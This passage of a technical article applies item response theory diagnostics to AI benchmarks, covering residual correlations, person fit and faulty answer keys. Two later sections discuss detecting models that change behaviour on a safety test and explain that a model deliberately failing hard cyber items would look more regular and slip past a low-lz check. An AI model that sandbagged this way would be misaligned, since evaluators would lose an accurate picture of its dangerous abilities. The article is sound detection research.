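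The baseline is negligible on a benchmark of 5,000 questions but matters when whole benchmarks serve as items. The AI models in Ho and colleagues' data had about seven scores each, and for seven items the formula gives a baseline of −0.17.

Eight AI models are also too few to support a conclusion. If the answers fitted the Rasch model, the exploit residuals would agree in sign for at least four of the eight about 26% of the time. With 80 AI models in the same proportions, the probability of agreement for at least 40 would be 0.15%.

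### How large a Q3 is too large

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found that analysts used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, most often 0.2, with little justification. They simulated data with no local dependence between items and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set. The 95th percentile of these maxima fell as the number of test-takers grew and rose with the number of items, so no single threshold suits every data set. They recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted item model and using the results to set the threshold.

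Their worked example uses teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity and impulsivity. The average Q3 was −0.12, as the formula predicts for nine items. The largest was 0.34, between "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn". In 10,000 simulated data sets, the largest Q3 exceeded 0.19 only 5% of the time, so 0.34 was clear evidence of dependence. An analyst who chose one pair in advance, instead of searching all 36, could detect dependence from a much smaller Q3, because the 5% threshold for a single pair was between 0.05 and 0.07.

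As a rough guide, Christensen and colleagues suggest treating a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average as a sign of dependence. This threshold comes from samples of 200 to 1,000 people and tests of 10 to 20 items, and it would fail badly on a typical AI benchmark. With 50 AI models, about 8% of independent question pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, which is around a million pairs on a 5,000-question benchmark. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies Q3 to an AI grader's verdicts on separate grading criteria, simulates its thresholds because it has only 48 test-takers.

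An analyst can also test all the pairs at once. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single-ability item model with an allowance for guessing to five benchmarks, using a pool of more than 3,000 language models. The paper checked the fit with M2, a statistic that compares observed and predicted success rates on single items and on pairs of items. By conventional limits, the fit was good on two benchmarks and acceptable on the other three. However, the paper had already dropped every item whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. That filter may have removed items that test a skill unrelated to the general one, so the fit of the remaining items is weak evidence that the original benchmarks measure a single ability.

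### Residual components and parallel analysis

Q3 measures the residual correlation for one pair of items at a time, whereas principal component analysis finds groups of items whose residuals move together. It finds the weighted sum of standardised residuals that varies most across test-takers, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component, its eigenvalue, is in units of items, so a component with an eigenvalue of 2 accounts for as much variation as two average items. In the table above, the largest component weights the exploit items positively and the algebra items negatively. Its eigenvalue is 2 out of a total of 4, compared with 1.33 if all six correlations had been at the baseline of −0.33.

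Rasch analysts usually compare the largest eigenvalue of the residual correlation matrix with a fixed limit, but they disagree about the limit. *Measurement of critical health literacy in primary school pupils* uses 1.5, while *Is the Patient Activation Measure a valid measure of osteoarthritis self-management attitudes* uses 2.0. Either limit would be useless for most AI data, because noise alone would exceed it. When residuals are pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(n/N))² for n items and N test-takers, which is about 65 for 5,000 items and 100 AI models.

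Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed limit with one derived from random data of the same size. To apply it to residuals, the analyst simulates answers from the fitted single-ability item model, refits the model to each simulated dataset, and records the eigenvalues. A component in the real data counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

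This protects against spurious dimensions but can miss a small real one. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 items test exploit writing and each pair of them has a Q3 of 0.3. Together they produce a component with an eigenvalue of about 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which can't be distinguished from noise components with eigenvalues of up to 65. If the analyst had named those 20 items in advance, the average Q3 over their 190 pairs would have a standard error of only about 0.007, so a value of 0.3 would be easy to detect. For dangerous capabilities, it is therefore much better to tag items by skill before the analysis than to rely on a component to reveal them.

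Other methods build the extra structure into the item model. Luo and colleagues place every AI model and item in a shared space, and the log-odds of success depend on the distance between them as well as on ability and difficulty. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the item model let the residuals of a particular pair of items correlate.

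### Differential item functioning

Sometimes the analyst already knows of groups among the AI models, such as those defined by developer or training method. If an item is harder for one group than for another at the same estimated ability, it shows differential item functioning, and its residuals differ between the groups.

Suppose 100 AI models have the same estimated ability, and the item model predicts a 60% success rate on some item. Forty of them had special training and solve it 75% of the time, while the other 60 solve it 50% of the time. The average residuals are +0.15 and −0.10, and the item is 1.1 logits easier for the specially trained group. That is a large effect, given that *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, a guide to a software package, uses half a logit as its practical criterion.

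If a second item had the same gap, the Q3 between the two items would be only about 0.06, well within the noise for 100 AI models. Comparing the groups on one item is much more likely to detect the gap, since the gap is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. But this comparison is possible only if someone has recorded which group each model belongs to.

Truong and Koyejo suggest using differential item functioning to find questions that are unfair to certain AI models because of their training data or architecture. For a forecaster, "unfair" may be the wrong word, because the favoured group may really have acquired a skill. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted language models' average probability of a correct answer against estimated ability, models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate branch. Weighting items by discrimination nearly merged the branches. As Takayama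 and Shimizu point out, this follows from how the two-parameter model estimates ability, so it is not evidence that the family differences disappeared.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real answers with answers simulated from a fitted Bayesian item model. Ames and Penfield describe the procedure, which for a cohort of AI models goes as follows:

1. Fit the item model by Bayesian methods. Each ability, difficulty and discrimination then has a range of plausible values with probabilities, called its posterior distribution.
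2. Draw one value for every ability and every item parameter.
3. Use those values to simulate a complete table of right and wrong answers.
4. Compute a discrepancy, meaning a number that captures the feature of interest, for the simulated table and for the real one. Q3 for a pair of items is one choice.
5. Repeat several hundred times and record how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one.

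That proportion is the posterior predictive p-value. For Q3, a value near 0 means the real residuals are more correlated than the item model predicts, and a value near 1 means they are less correlated. Analysts typically flag values below 0.05 or above 0.95. Christensen and colleagues use a similar method but simulate from a single set of best estimates. This ignores uncertainty about those estimates, which is considerable when the cohort is small.

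Sinharay, Johnson and Stern (2006), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Item Response Theory Models*, stress the choice of discrepancy, which serves as the test statistic. To detect a missing ability, the discrepancy has to involve at least two items. One good choice is the odds ratio, which is the number of test-takers who solved both items times the number who failed both, divided by the product of the two numbers who solved only one. In the earlier example of a cohort split between good and poor cyber models, 34% solved both questions, 34% failed both, and 16% solved each one alone. The odds ratio is 4.5, whereas independent answers would give 1. In a cohort with varied general ability, the odds ratio exceeds 1 even without a cyber skill, so the observed value has to be compared with the values in the simulated data rather than with 1. Sinharay and Johnson (2003), in *Simulation Studies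 Applying Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Assessing Fit*, found that odds ratios were powerful for detecting several kinds of misfit.

Levy (2006) tested eleven discrepancy measures on simulated data in the dissertation *Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Multidimensionality in Item Response Theory and Bayesian Networks*, and Levy, Mislevy and Sinharay (2009) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Multidimensionality in Item Response Theory*. Each test in the dissertation had 32 items. In the condition shown below, 2,500 test-takers answered, and two pairs of items each drew on an extra ability as well as the main one. The table gives the share of checks on those pairs that raised a flag after Levy fitted a single-ability item model.

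| Correlation between abilities | Q3, extra ability weighted equally | Odds ratio, weighted equally | Q3, half weight | Odds ratio, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 70% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 11% | 6% | 3% |

When the data had only one ability, Q3 gave a false alarm 8% of the time and the odds ratio 4% of the time. The checks therefore did no better than chance when the abilities were correlated at 0.9 and the extra ability had half weight, even though the sample was larger than most AI cohorts.

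Dependence within a group of related items also became harder to detect when more of the test drew on the extra abilities, because the fitted ability became a blend of all of them and absorbed much of the shared variation. Pairs of items that drew on different extra abilities began to show negative dependence instead. A cyber dimension could go undetected in this way in a benchmark made mostly of cyber items.

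An item's percentage correct did not detect the extra abilities in any of Levy's conditions. Each item has its own difficulty parameter, which adjusts to reproduce the item's success rate no matter how wrong the rest of the item model is. An AI model's total score has the same weakness, because the estimated ability adjusts to match it. The distribution of total scores across test-takers can reveal other kinds of misfit, and Sinharay and Johnson sometimes found it useful.

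*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, shows that AI models with similar total scores can differ on particular classes of tasks. Its top five models differed by only 1.1 percentage points on the full suite of 84 tasks, less than the 2.0 points that luck would produce among five identical models. The spread was 5.0 points on tasks that required writing scripts, where luck would produce 2.3, and 12.5 points on tasks that required changing the game scene, where luck would produce 4.0. Like a posterior predictive check, this method compares real results with simulated ones, but it is not Bayesian.

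### Leave-one-out prediction

A posterior predictive check can show that an item model fails to reproduce some feature of the data, but it uses the same answers to fit the model and to test it. Leave-one-out prediction shows which of several item models predicts best. The analyst removes one answer, fits a model to the rest, and scores the model on the probability it gave to the removed answer, usually by taking the logarithm. After repeating this for every answer, the analyst can compare the average score of a single-ability model with that of a two-ability one.

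The average log score can hide an extra ability that odds ratios for pairs of cyber items show clearly. In the cohort split between good and poor cyber models, the single-ability item model gives every cyber answer a probability of 50%, for an average log score of −0.69. A two-ability item model that used each AI model's other cyber answers to infer its type would score −0.50. If only 20 of 5,000 items are about cybersecurity, this gain of 0.19 shrinks to less than 0.001 per answer over the whole benchmark, so an analyst who looks only at the average could dismiss the extra ability as worthless.

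Which answers the analyst leaves out also matters. An AI model's cyber ability can be estimated from 19 of its 20 cyber answers, but if all 20 are missing, the two-ability item model can estimate it only from general ability and any known link between the two. Forecasting is closer to this harder case, since a forecaster wants to predict the results of AI models that have not taken any of the tests.

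### Why residuals correlate

A high Q3 may come from a second ability, but near-duplicate items, contamination and grading can also cause it. Christensen and colleagues give an example of near-duplicates from health surveys, where anyone who can walk several miles can necessarily walk one. Two benchmark questions from the same template may be linked almost as tightly. A language model's answers can be linked even though it has no memory of one question when it answers the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* explains that both answers may depend on a shared factor other than general ability.

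Near-duplicate items usually produce high residual correlations within isolated pairs or small clusters. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) has a language model rate how much incidental content two items share, then checks whether pairs with higher ratings also have higher residual correlations. A more direct test is to rewrite one item with a different story and format but the same required skill. If the correlation disappears, the shared story or format was responsible for it.

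The usual remedy for near-duplicates is to merge them into one item with a combined score. In the Danish data, merging gave a better fit than deleting items. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies item models to university grades, merges pairs of courses repeatedly until no Q3 exceeds the threshold. If a benchmark has a hidden cyber dimension, this routine could erase the evidence for that dimension, as could removing misfitting items one at a time. The *Cookbook* also warns that a low Q3 does not guarantee independence.

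Contamination, where test questions appear in AI models' training data, produces correlations among leaked items whatever their subject. *OpenGameEval* compared 46 tasks with withheld solutions and 38 with public ones. If newer AI models had trained on the public solutions, they should have improved more on those tasks. Across four model families, the average difference in improvement was −1.0 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to +5.0), so there was no sign of growing contamination. But the comparison would miss contamination shared by older and newer models, which is the kind most likely to look like a stable dimension.

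A shared grader can also make residuals correlate. If a language model grades free-form answers and favours long ones, wordy AI models will get positive residuals on every item it grades. Using several graders helps only if their errors differ. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement between AI graders as a sign that a grading criterion is usable, and its analysis assumes that the graders err independently. Checking agreement would not reveal a bias that all the graders share, and such a bias could even raise their agreement. Regrading a sample with people, or with a program that checks the result, would expose it.

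The evidence for a second ability is strongest when the residual correlation appears across items with different wording and formats, persists with a different grader, and recurs on new private items. Few studies of AI models test all three conditions.

### Related models are not independent test-takers

All the thresholds so far assume that test-takers are independent, but AI cohorts often include several versions of one model, or the same model at different effort settings, which control how long it reasons before answering. They may also include models trained on another model's outputs (distillations). Related models tend to share gaps and mistakes. When *OpenGameEval* grouped its 13 AI models by provider, 79% of the variation in ability was between providers rather than within them.

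Related AI models can make chance patterns look like structure. Suppose a cohort of 100 AI models consists of 20 families of five, and the members of each family give identical answers. Each lucky answer then counts five times. Because the cohort has only 20 independent test-takers, the standard error of Q3 is about 0.22 instead of 0.10, and the share of independent item pairs with a Q3 above 0.2 rises from about 2% to 20%. Real families give less similar answers. If the residuals of family members correlated at 0.5 on each item, the 100 models would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones for estimating Q3.

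Parallel analysis can find several extra dimensions where there are none. If the analyst simulates 100 independent AI models answering 5,000 items, the noise eigenvalues reach about 65. But if the real data contain only 20 distinct answer patterns, noise can produce eigenvalues of about 280, which the analyst would mistake for extra dimensions.

Keeping one AI model per family avoids the problem but throws away data. The analyst can instead give families a shared component in the simulations, or resample whole families when estimating uncertainty. None of these methods can distinguish a family's inherited quirk from a real skill that came from its developer's training. A second dimension is convincing only if several unrelated families show the same pattern.

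### Abilities that rise in lockstep

Even unlimited data cannot separate two abilities that always move together. Suppose the log-odds of solving an item depend on general ability θ₁ and cyber ability θ₂:

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − c,

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights and c is a constant that makes it harder or easier. If every AI model in the cohort has θ₂ = kθ₁ + m, for fixed numbers k and m, then

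log-odds = (a₁ + ka₂)θ₁ − (c − a₂m).

If the abilities in a multi-ability item model are linearly related, the model is equivalent to a two-parameter model with a single ability. Both models give every possible table of answers the same probability, so Q3, residual components, posterior predictive checks and leave-one-out prediction cannot distinguish them. Levy notes a special case in which the abilities correlate perfectly and the item's discrimination is the sum of its weights. If the relationship between the abilities is nonlinear, the items' curves may no longer be logistic and item fit may suffer, but one number per AI model is still enough to describe its abilities.

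A perfect correlation between the two abilities is unlikely, but general progress can bring a cohort close to it. Suppose both abilities have risen together over several years, so that an AI model's release date contributes a shared standard deviation of 2 logits, and each ability also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Across the cohort, the two abilities then correlate at 0.94, above the highest correlation that Levy tested. Yet two AI models released on the same day would typically differ by more than half a logit in cyber ability.

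When two abilities vary together exactly across AI models, adding more questions or more models of the same kind does not separate them. That requires models in which one ability has changed without the other, for instance because a developer deliberately trained or removed it. A forecaster without such models has to judge from other evidence whether the abilities will keep varying together, because the forecast would be wrong if they stopped.

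## Person-fit statistics applied to language models

A language model's answers can be too irregular or too regular for its estimated ability. Studies comparing models with people have mostly found answers that are too regular. Researchers who compare language models with one another have instead used person fit to look for irregular patterns, including deliberate ones.

### Simulated people on a human scale

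In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) tested whether a language model could replace human volunteers in the trial run of a questionnaire. They used 14 statements about digital skills from a Korean survey, seven about personal computers and seven about mobile devices, each rated on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". They estimated the item difficulties from the responses of 6,245 adults and held them fixed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered the same items in the role of 1,300 fictional people, whose age, education, region and sex matched the population's. The "persons" are therefore one language model in many roles, and they report skills without demonstrating them.

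| | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Person infit below 0.70, computer items | 38% | 43% |
| Person infit below 0.70, mobile items | 37% | 53% |
| Items with infit below 0.70 | 0 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Use of the lowest category, computer items | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Use of the lowest category, mobile items | 13.7% | 0.3% |

The person-fit result is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than a third of real people also had an infit below 0.70, the usual threshold for overfit. With only seven answers per person, few can be unexpected. The share below 0.70 was higher among simulated people by only 5 percentage points on computers and 16 on mobile devices. Item fit gives clearer evidence, since each item's infit pools answers from more than 1,100 simulated people. Twelve items had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68. When Song and Hong generated 200 data sets from the human item model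 at the same abilities, no item had an infit below 0.70.

The remaining two items, both about removing malware, had high infits of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other items, they were about 1.8 logits harder in the language model's answers than in people's. When Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties from the simulated answers, the infits fell to 0.73 and 1.08. Most of the misfit on these items therefore came from the difference in difficulty rather than from erratic answers.

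Song and Hong conclude that simulated answers can't replace a human trial. Internal consistency, a common measure of a questionnaire's quality, was nearly as high as in the human data. Yet a developer who relied on the simulated computer answers would have merged the two lowest categories and added only harder items, both of which would have been wrong for the real population. Changing the instructions, reversing the categories and adding personal details never raised use of the lowest category above 1.3%. Song and Hong also advise against using low infit to detect synthetic data, because counting lowest-category answers worked equally well.

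### School tests

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared models with people on tests that have right answers. They tested 18 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 549 reading, history and economics questions from a US school assessment and 504 reading questions for learners of English. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to each of the four options with the share of students who chose it.

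The larger models put almost all the probability on one option, even where students were divided. Säuberli and colleagues then spread each model's probabilities more evenly across the options to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They tuned this adjustment on the same data they used for the test, which favored the models. Even so, only a few very large models beat a baseline that gave the correct option the same probability every time, and they did so on only one set of reading questions.

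Question difficulty also differed between the models and students. On the question set where the two matched best, a model's probability of the correct answer correlated at 0.32 to 0.56 with the share of students who got it right. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident when the question was harder for students. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

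Säuberli and colleagues' results imply two opposite effects on fit, although they did not compute infit or lz. On a scale calibrated with people, a model's high confidence would lower its infit, and ordering the items by difficulty differently from people would raise it, so a model with both traits could still have an infit near 1.

### Near-deterministic answers and overfit

In one formulation of the Rasch model, a test-taker solves an item when θ − b + e is above zero, where e is a random error. The errors are independent across items and test-takers and follow a logistic distribution, which gives a success probability of σ(θ − b). For a human test-taker, e covers lapses of attention, lucky guesses and odd gaps in knowledge.

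A language model that always gives the same answer to an item has the same error e each time, but this alone does not cause overfit. If its fixed errors vary across items as much as the Rasch model assumes, one table of its answers looks just like that of a person who answered each item once. Overfit appears when the errors are too small across items. If they are a third of the assumed size, a respondent one logit above an item's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time instead of 73%, and the expected z² on that item drops from 1 to 0.48.

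Song and Hong's simulated people seem to have answered with too little random error. When 200 of them answered three times, the variance of their estimated abilities between repetitions was only about a third of what the human item model implies. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on a European attitude survey. The description of a person accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the answers of the matched people. Repeating the questions added only 12% as much variation as the description left unexplained among the matched people.

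Using one language model for every role also breaks the independence assumption. If the model responds oddly to an item, it probably does so in all 1,300 roles. These shared errors don't average out as independent errors would, so they shift the item's estimated difficulty, as happened with the malware items. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that overfit can indicate dependent items and can make standard errors too small and reliability too high. A forecaster would then be too confident about the estimated abilities.

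This overfit largely disappears when the item difficulties are estimated from the language models' own answers. Suppose every respondent's log-odds of success are 3(θ − b) on the human scale. A Rasch analysis of these respondents alone gives abilities of 3θ and difficulties of 3b, which predict the answers correctly, so infit returns to about 1. Song and Hong found much the same when they calibrated the items on simulated answers. The difficulties spread over 8 logits for computers and 12 for mobile devices, compared with about 2 in the human data. Researchers usually calibrate AI benchmarks on AI models, so a low infit on these benchmarks mostly means that one model or item is more regular than the rest of the cohort.

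The scoring method can also change how regular a language model's responses appear. Takayama and Shimizu show how to replace the right-or-wrong score with the probability that the language model assigns to the correct option. If the item model predicts 0.7 and the language model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.7, the residual is zero. Right-or-wrong scoring would leave a residual of +0.3 or −0.7. The usual infit formula divides by the variance of right-or-wrong answers, so a language model that behaves exactly as predicted would show extreme overfit. Takayama and Shimizu's estimation method does not assume that variance.

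A grader that is sensitive to small differences in wording can make a model's scores less repeatable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the same questions to the same models again, the scores typically changed on 25% of items with such a grader, compared with 2.8% with a stable one.

### Improbable successes on a medical test

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied person fit to a capability test. They gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions on 11 topics and kept the 645 questions that were related closely enough to the rest of their topic. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic. Their person-fit statistic, Zh, is a standardised log-likelihood like lz, and they flagged values below −1.96.

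Flagged patterns occurred at every level of ability but were most common among weak models. Most weak models that correctly answered at least three very hard questions (those that fewer than 20% of all models solved) fell below the cut-off. In an appendix, Luo, Wu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format, although in the main text they leave the cause open for any individual model.

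Guessing seems a simpler explanation. A random guess on a four-option question is correct 25% of the time, but the two-parameter model has no guessing parameter. For a test-taker with ability −1.5 and a question with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, it predicts a 3% chance of a correct answer. Over 20 such questions, that amounts to 0.6 correct answers, while guessing yields about 5.

One difference in the same data looks more like a separate skill. Kimi K2, a mid-ranking model overall, scored about one standard deviation above GPT-5, the overall leader, on communication and interpersonal skills. Only 31 questions on that topic remained after screening, so the estimate is rough. Zh could not have flagged this gap, because each topic had its own ability estimate and Zh measured only the fit within a topic.

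### Changed behaviour on a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person fit to look for models that behave differently during a test. They collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. A "correct" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, usually a safe one, so ability here is a tendency to give the rewarded answers.

No single ability describes the whole suite. Factor analysis of the 134 models with complete results gave three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual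 harm at 0.65.

The evidence for more than one dimension is strong, but the exact number is uncertain. In multidimensional item models fitted directly to the answers, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. But BIC, which penalises extra parameters, favoured two dimensions. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 models, so similarities among them may account for some of the weaker structure.

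On the pooled suite, a strict model would misfit even if its behaviour had not changed, because it would pass most of the harmful-request items and fail many of the harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by computing lz on 196 items from HarmBench alone. They set the cut-off at −0.87, the value that 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below. The normal table is unreliable for lz, and its cut-off of −1.28 would have caught fewer of the changed models.

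They then computed lz for runs in which they had deliberately changed a model's behaviour on some or all of the items.

| Where behaviour changed | Runs flagged by lz |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Another subset of items | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| All items | 11 of 31 (35%) |

With so few runs, the 95% interval for the last figure is roughly 21% to 53%. A perfectly even change would have triggered alarms only at the 10% false-alarm rate. The alarm rate for all-item changes was 18%, 20% and 70% in three versions of the experiment, so the change in the last version was probably less even.

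Comparing a model's estimated ability with its past record worked much better for the all-item runs. The all-item changes raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with about 0.3 for the partial ones. With a 40-item test, this comparison caught 84% of the all-item runs, and using both checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs of every kind. Using both also adds together their false alarms.

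A false-alarm rate of 10% is acceptable for a first screen, but most alarms will be false if changed behaviour is rare. If 2 models out of 200 had changed their behaviour on some items, lz would probably flag both, along with about 20 ordinary models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that future models will need a new calibration, and that models trained to vary their behaviour adversarially are likely to be harder to detect.

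Comparing a model with its past records is also less useful for forecasting, because a new frontier model has none. If such a model underperforms evenly on every kind of item, neither check can distinguish it from a weaker model.

### Hidden skills and missing skills

Uneven departures are easier to detect but just as hard to explain. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 3 logits on general items but answers cyber items as if its ability were 0. It may never have learned the skill, its developer may have removed the knowledge, or it may be underperforming on purpose. If the chances of success are the same in all three cases, any given set of answers is as likely in one case as in another, so no fit statistic can distinguish them. A forecaster needs to know which it is, because a model that hides the skill may already be dangerous in a way that a model without it is not yet.

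Hiding a skill may also be harder to detect than the HarmBench results suggest. The changes there raised scores, and in one set of runs they affected the model's worst category, so many of the new successes were probably on hard items, where a success changes lz sharply. An AI model that hides a dangerous skill produces extra failures, which the item model already predicts on hard items.

An AI model that answers honestly would solve about 5 of 20 cyber items that lie one logit above its ability. If it deliberately fails all 20, each failure has a z² of only 0.37, and the log-likelihood is about 5.4 higher than expected. This raises lz, so the responses look more regular than honest ones and a check for low lz misses them. Deliberate failures stand out only on items that the model should find easy, so a test for them needs easy cyber items as well as hard ones. Even then, the evaluator needs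 other evidence, such as results from the same model under different conditions, to tell whether the skill is hidden or missing.

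## Misfit caused by faulty benchmark items

An AI model can also fail an easy item because the item is broken. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have several defensible answers, or the grader may reject a correct answer because of its format. A wrong key mostly lowers the scores of able models, so in a table of results they can appear to lack a skill.

Faulty items can change rankings a great deal. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are invalid. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

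### What a wrong key does to the statistics

Suppose a four-option question has a true difficulty of 0, and equal numbers of AI models have abilities of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The answer key lists the wrong option. Models that know the answer score zero, while the others pick one of the three incorrect options at random and match the key a third of the time.

| Ability | Success with the right key | Success with the wrong key | Rasch prediction for the wrong-key data |
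|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 29% | 1% |
| −1 | 27% | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 4% | 41% |

Overall success drops from 50% to 17%, so the Rasch model gives the question a high difficulty, about 2.3. It then predicts almost no successes in the weakest group, but that group does best. The expected infit is 1.7 and outfit is 7.8.

The two-parameter model fits the same data with a discrimination of about −0.5, meaning that success falls as ability rises. Outfit for that curve is about 1 again, so an analyst who uses the two-parameter model should check the discriminations, rather than outfit, for wrong answer keys. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* supports this with real data. It compared more than 100 statistics by how well they ranked known bad questions above good ones, in random samples of 50 language models and 200 questions.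 Two-parameter discrimination had an average rank of 19, while outfit from the same item model came 95th and infit 106th.

### Three audits of AI benchmarks

*Fantastic Bugs* starts from the common practice of reporting a benchmark's mean score. If the total score contains all the information that the answers give about ability, the Rasch model must be true, and every pair of items must correlate positively. The audit measured the tetrachoric correlation between items, which estimates how strongly two continuous skills would have to correlate to produce the observed right and wrong answers. It covered nine benchmarks, including medical questions, Thai school exams and a safety test, with 40 to 91 language models on each.

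Reviewers then read 50 suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, they found real faults in 42 of the 50, a precision of 84%. According to one MMLU answer key, a "parsimonious" statistical model is one with too many variables. On GSM8K, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because of grading, so picking questions at random there would have given a precision of roughly 30%. A precision such as 84% should be compared with a baseline like this one.

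Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, designed a more specific test for wrong keys. They used a four-parameter item model,

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the success rate of very weak models and d is the ceiling that very strong ones approach. They fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. In the second fit, success falls towards zero as ability rises. If that curve explained the answers better, they flagged the item.

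The data covered 114 AI models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some of which ask a model to choose the better of several responses. The test flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items where the right label was debatable. Of all 874, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The method also worked with fewer models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

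These figures rely on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which was given arguments by strong models for and against each label. The test flags items on which strong models' answers differ from the key, so a mistake that these models share with GPT-5.4 could cause an item to be flagged and then lead GPT-5.4 to confirm the flag. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of test-takers barely changed the ranking of items, but that does not rule out shared mistakes. Land and Bikel read the most strongly flagged items themselves, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label that was debatable.

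The method in the scalability paper doesn't use an item model. Its coefficient measures how much of the variation in one item an increasing function of another item can explain, and is negative if the two items move in opposite directions. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the squared correlation with the sign of the original correlation. An item's score is the average of its coefficients with all the other items, and reviewers start with the lowest-scoring items.

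The paper reports the probability that a random bad item ranks as more suspicious than a random good one. This was 0.91 for high-school maths, 0.87 for GSM8K and 0.86 for five MMLU subjects. An item's ordinary correlation with the rest of the test gave 0.79, 0.87 and 0.87 on the same three sets, so the new coefficient was clearly better only on high-school maths. The comparison is somewhat circular because the list of bad MMLU questions came from the *Fantastic Bugs* audit, whose reviewers had read questions that a correlation method picked out. Any bad question that correlated well with the others probably never made the list.

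### Does a shared training objective imply one ability?

All three audits assume that one ability dominates the results. The scalability paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that language models share the objective of predicting internet text, and presents the five MMLU subjects (chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra and US foreign policy) as a check.

The check is weak because its MMLU result is the 0.86 for finding bad questions, which several abilities could produce just as well as a single ability could. If chemistry and computer security were separate abilities that correlated at 0.7, sound questions on the two subjects would still correlate positively, and a question with a wrong answer key would still stand out.

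*Fantastic Bugs* works out the general case. With several abilities, the covariance between items j and k has approximately the same sign as

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ,

where λⱼ and λₖ list the two items' weights on the abilities and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the abilities. If the abilities correlate positively and no weight is negative, the result cannot be negative. A clearly negative discrimination therefore points to a wrong key more than to a missing ability, whereas a value near zero could mean either. The exception is a pair of abilities that trade off, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. A search for negative correlations on their pooled test could flag perfectly good items.

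The scalability paper acknowledges that its method may flag too many items on a strongly multidimensional test, and recommends applying it within topics.

### How deleting misfits can hide a second ability

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 20 on hacking and 980 on general ability, and each item correlates at 0.5 with the ability it tests. If the two abilities correlate at 0.6 across AI models, a hacking item correlates at about 0.31 with the total score. If they correlate at 0.3, that correlation drops to about 0.16.

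An auditor who deletes items below 0.2 would keep the hacking items in the first case but remove all 20 in the second. The second case is the dangerous one for a forecaster because hacking ability is then largely independent of the general trend. The remaining items would fit a single-ability model very well, and the auditor might take this as proof that the benchmark measures only one ability.

Even the definition of a bad item can produce this result. The scalability paper counts an item as bad if it draws on skills outside the test's intended subject. That definition makes sense for a maths exam, but on a general benchmark it could cover any item that needs an unusual skill.

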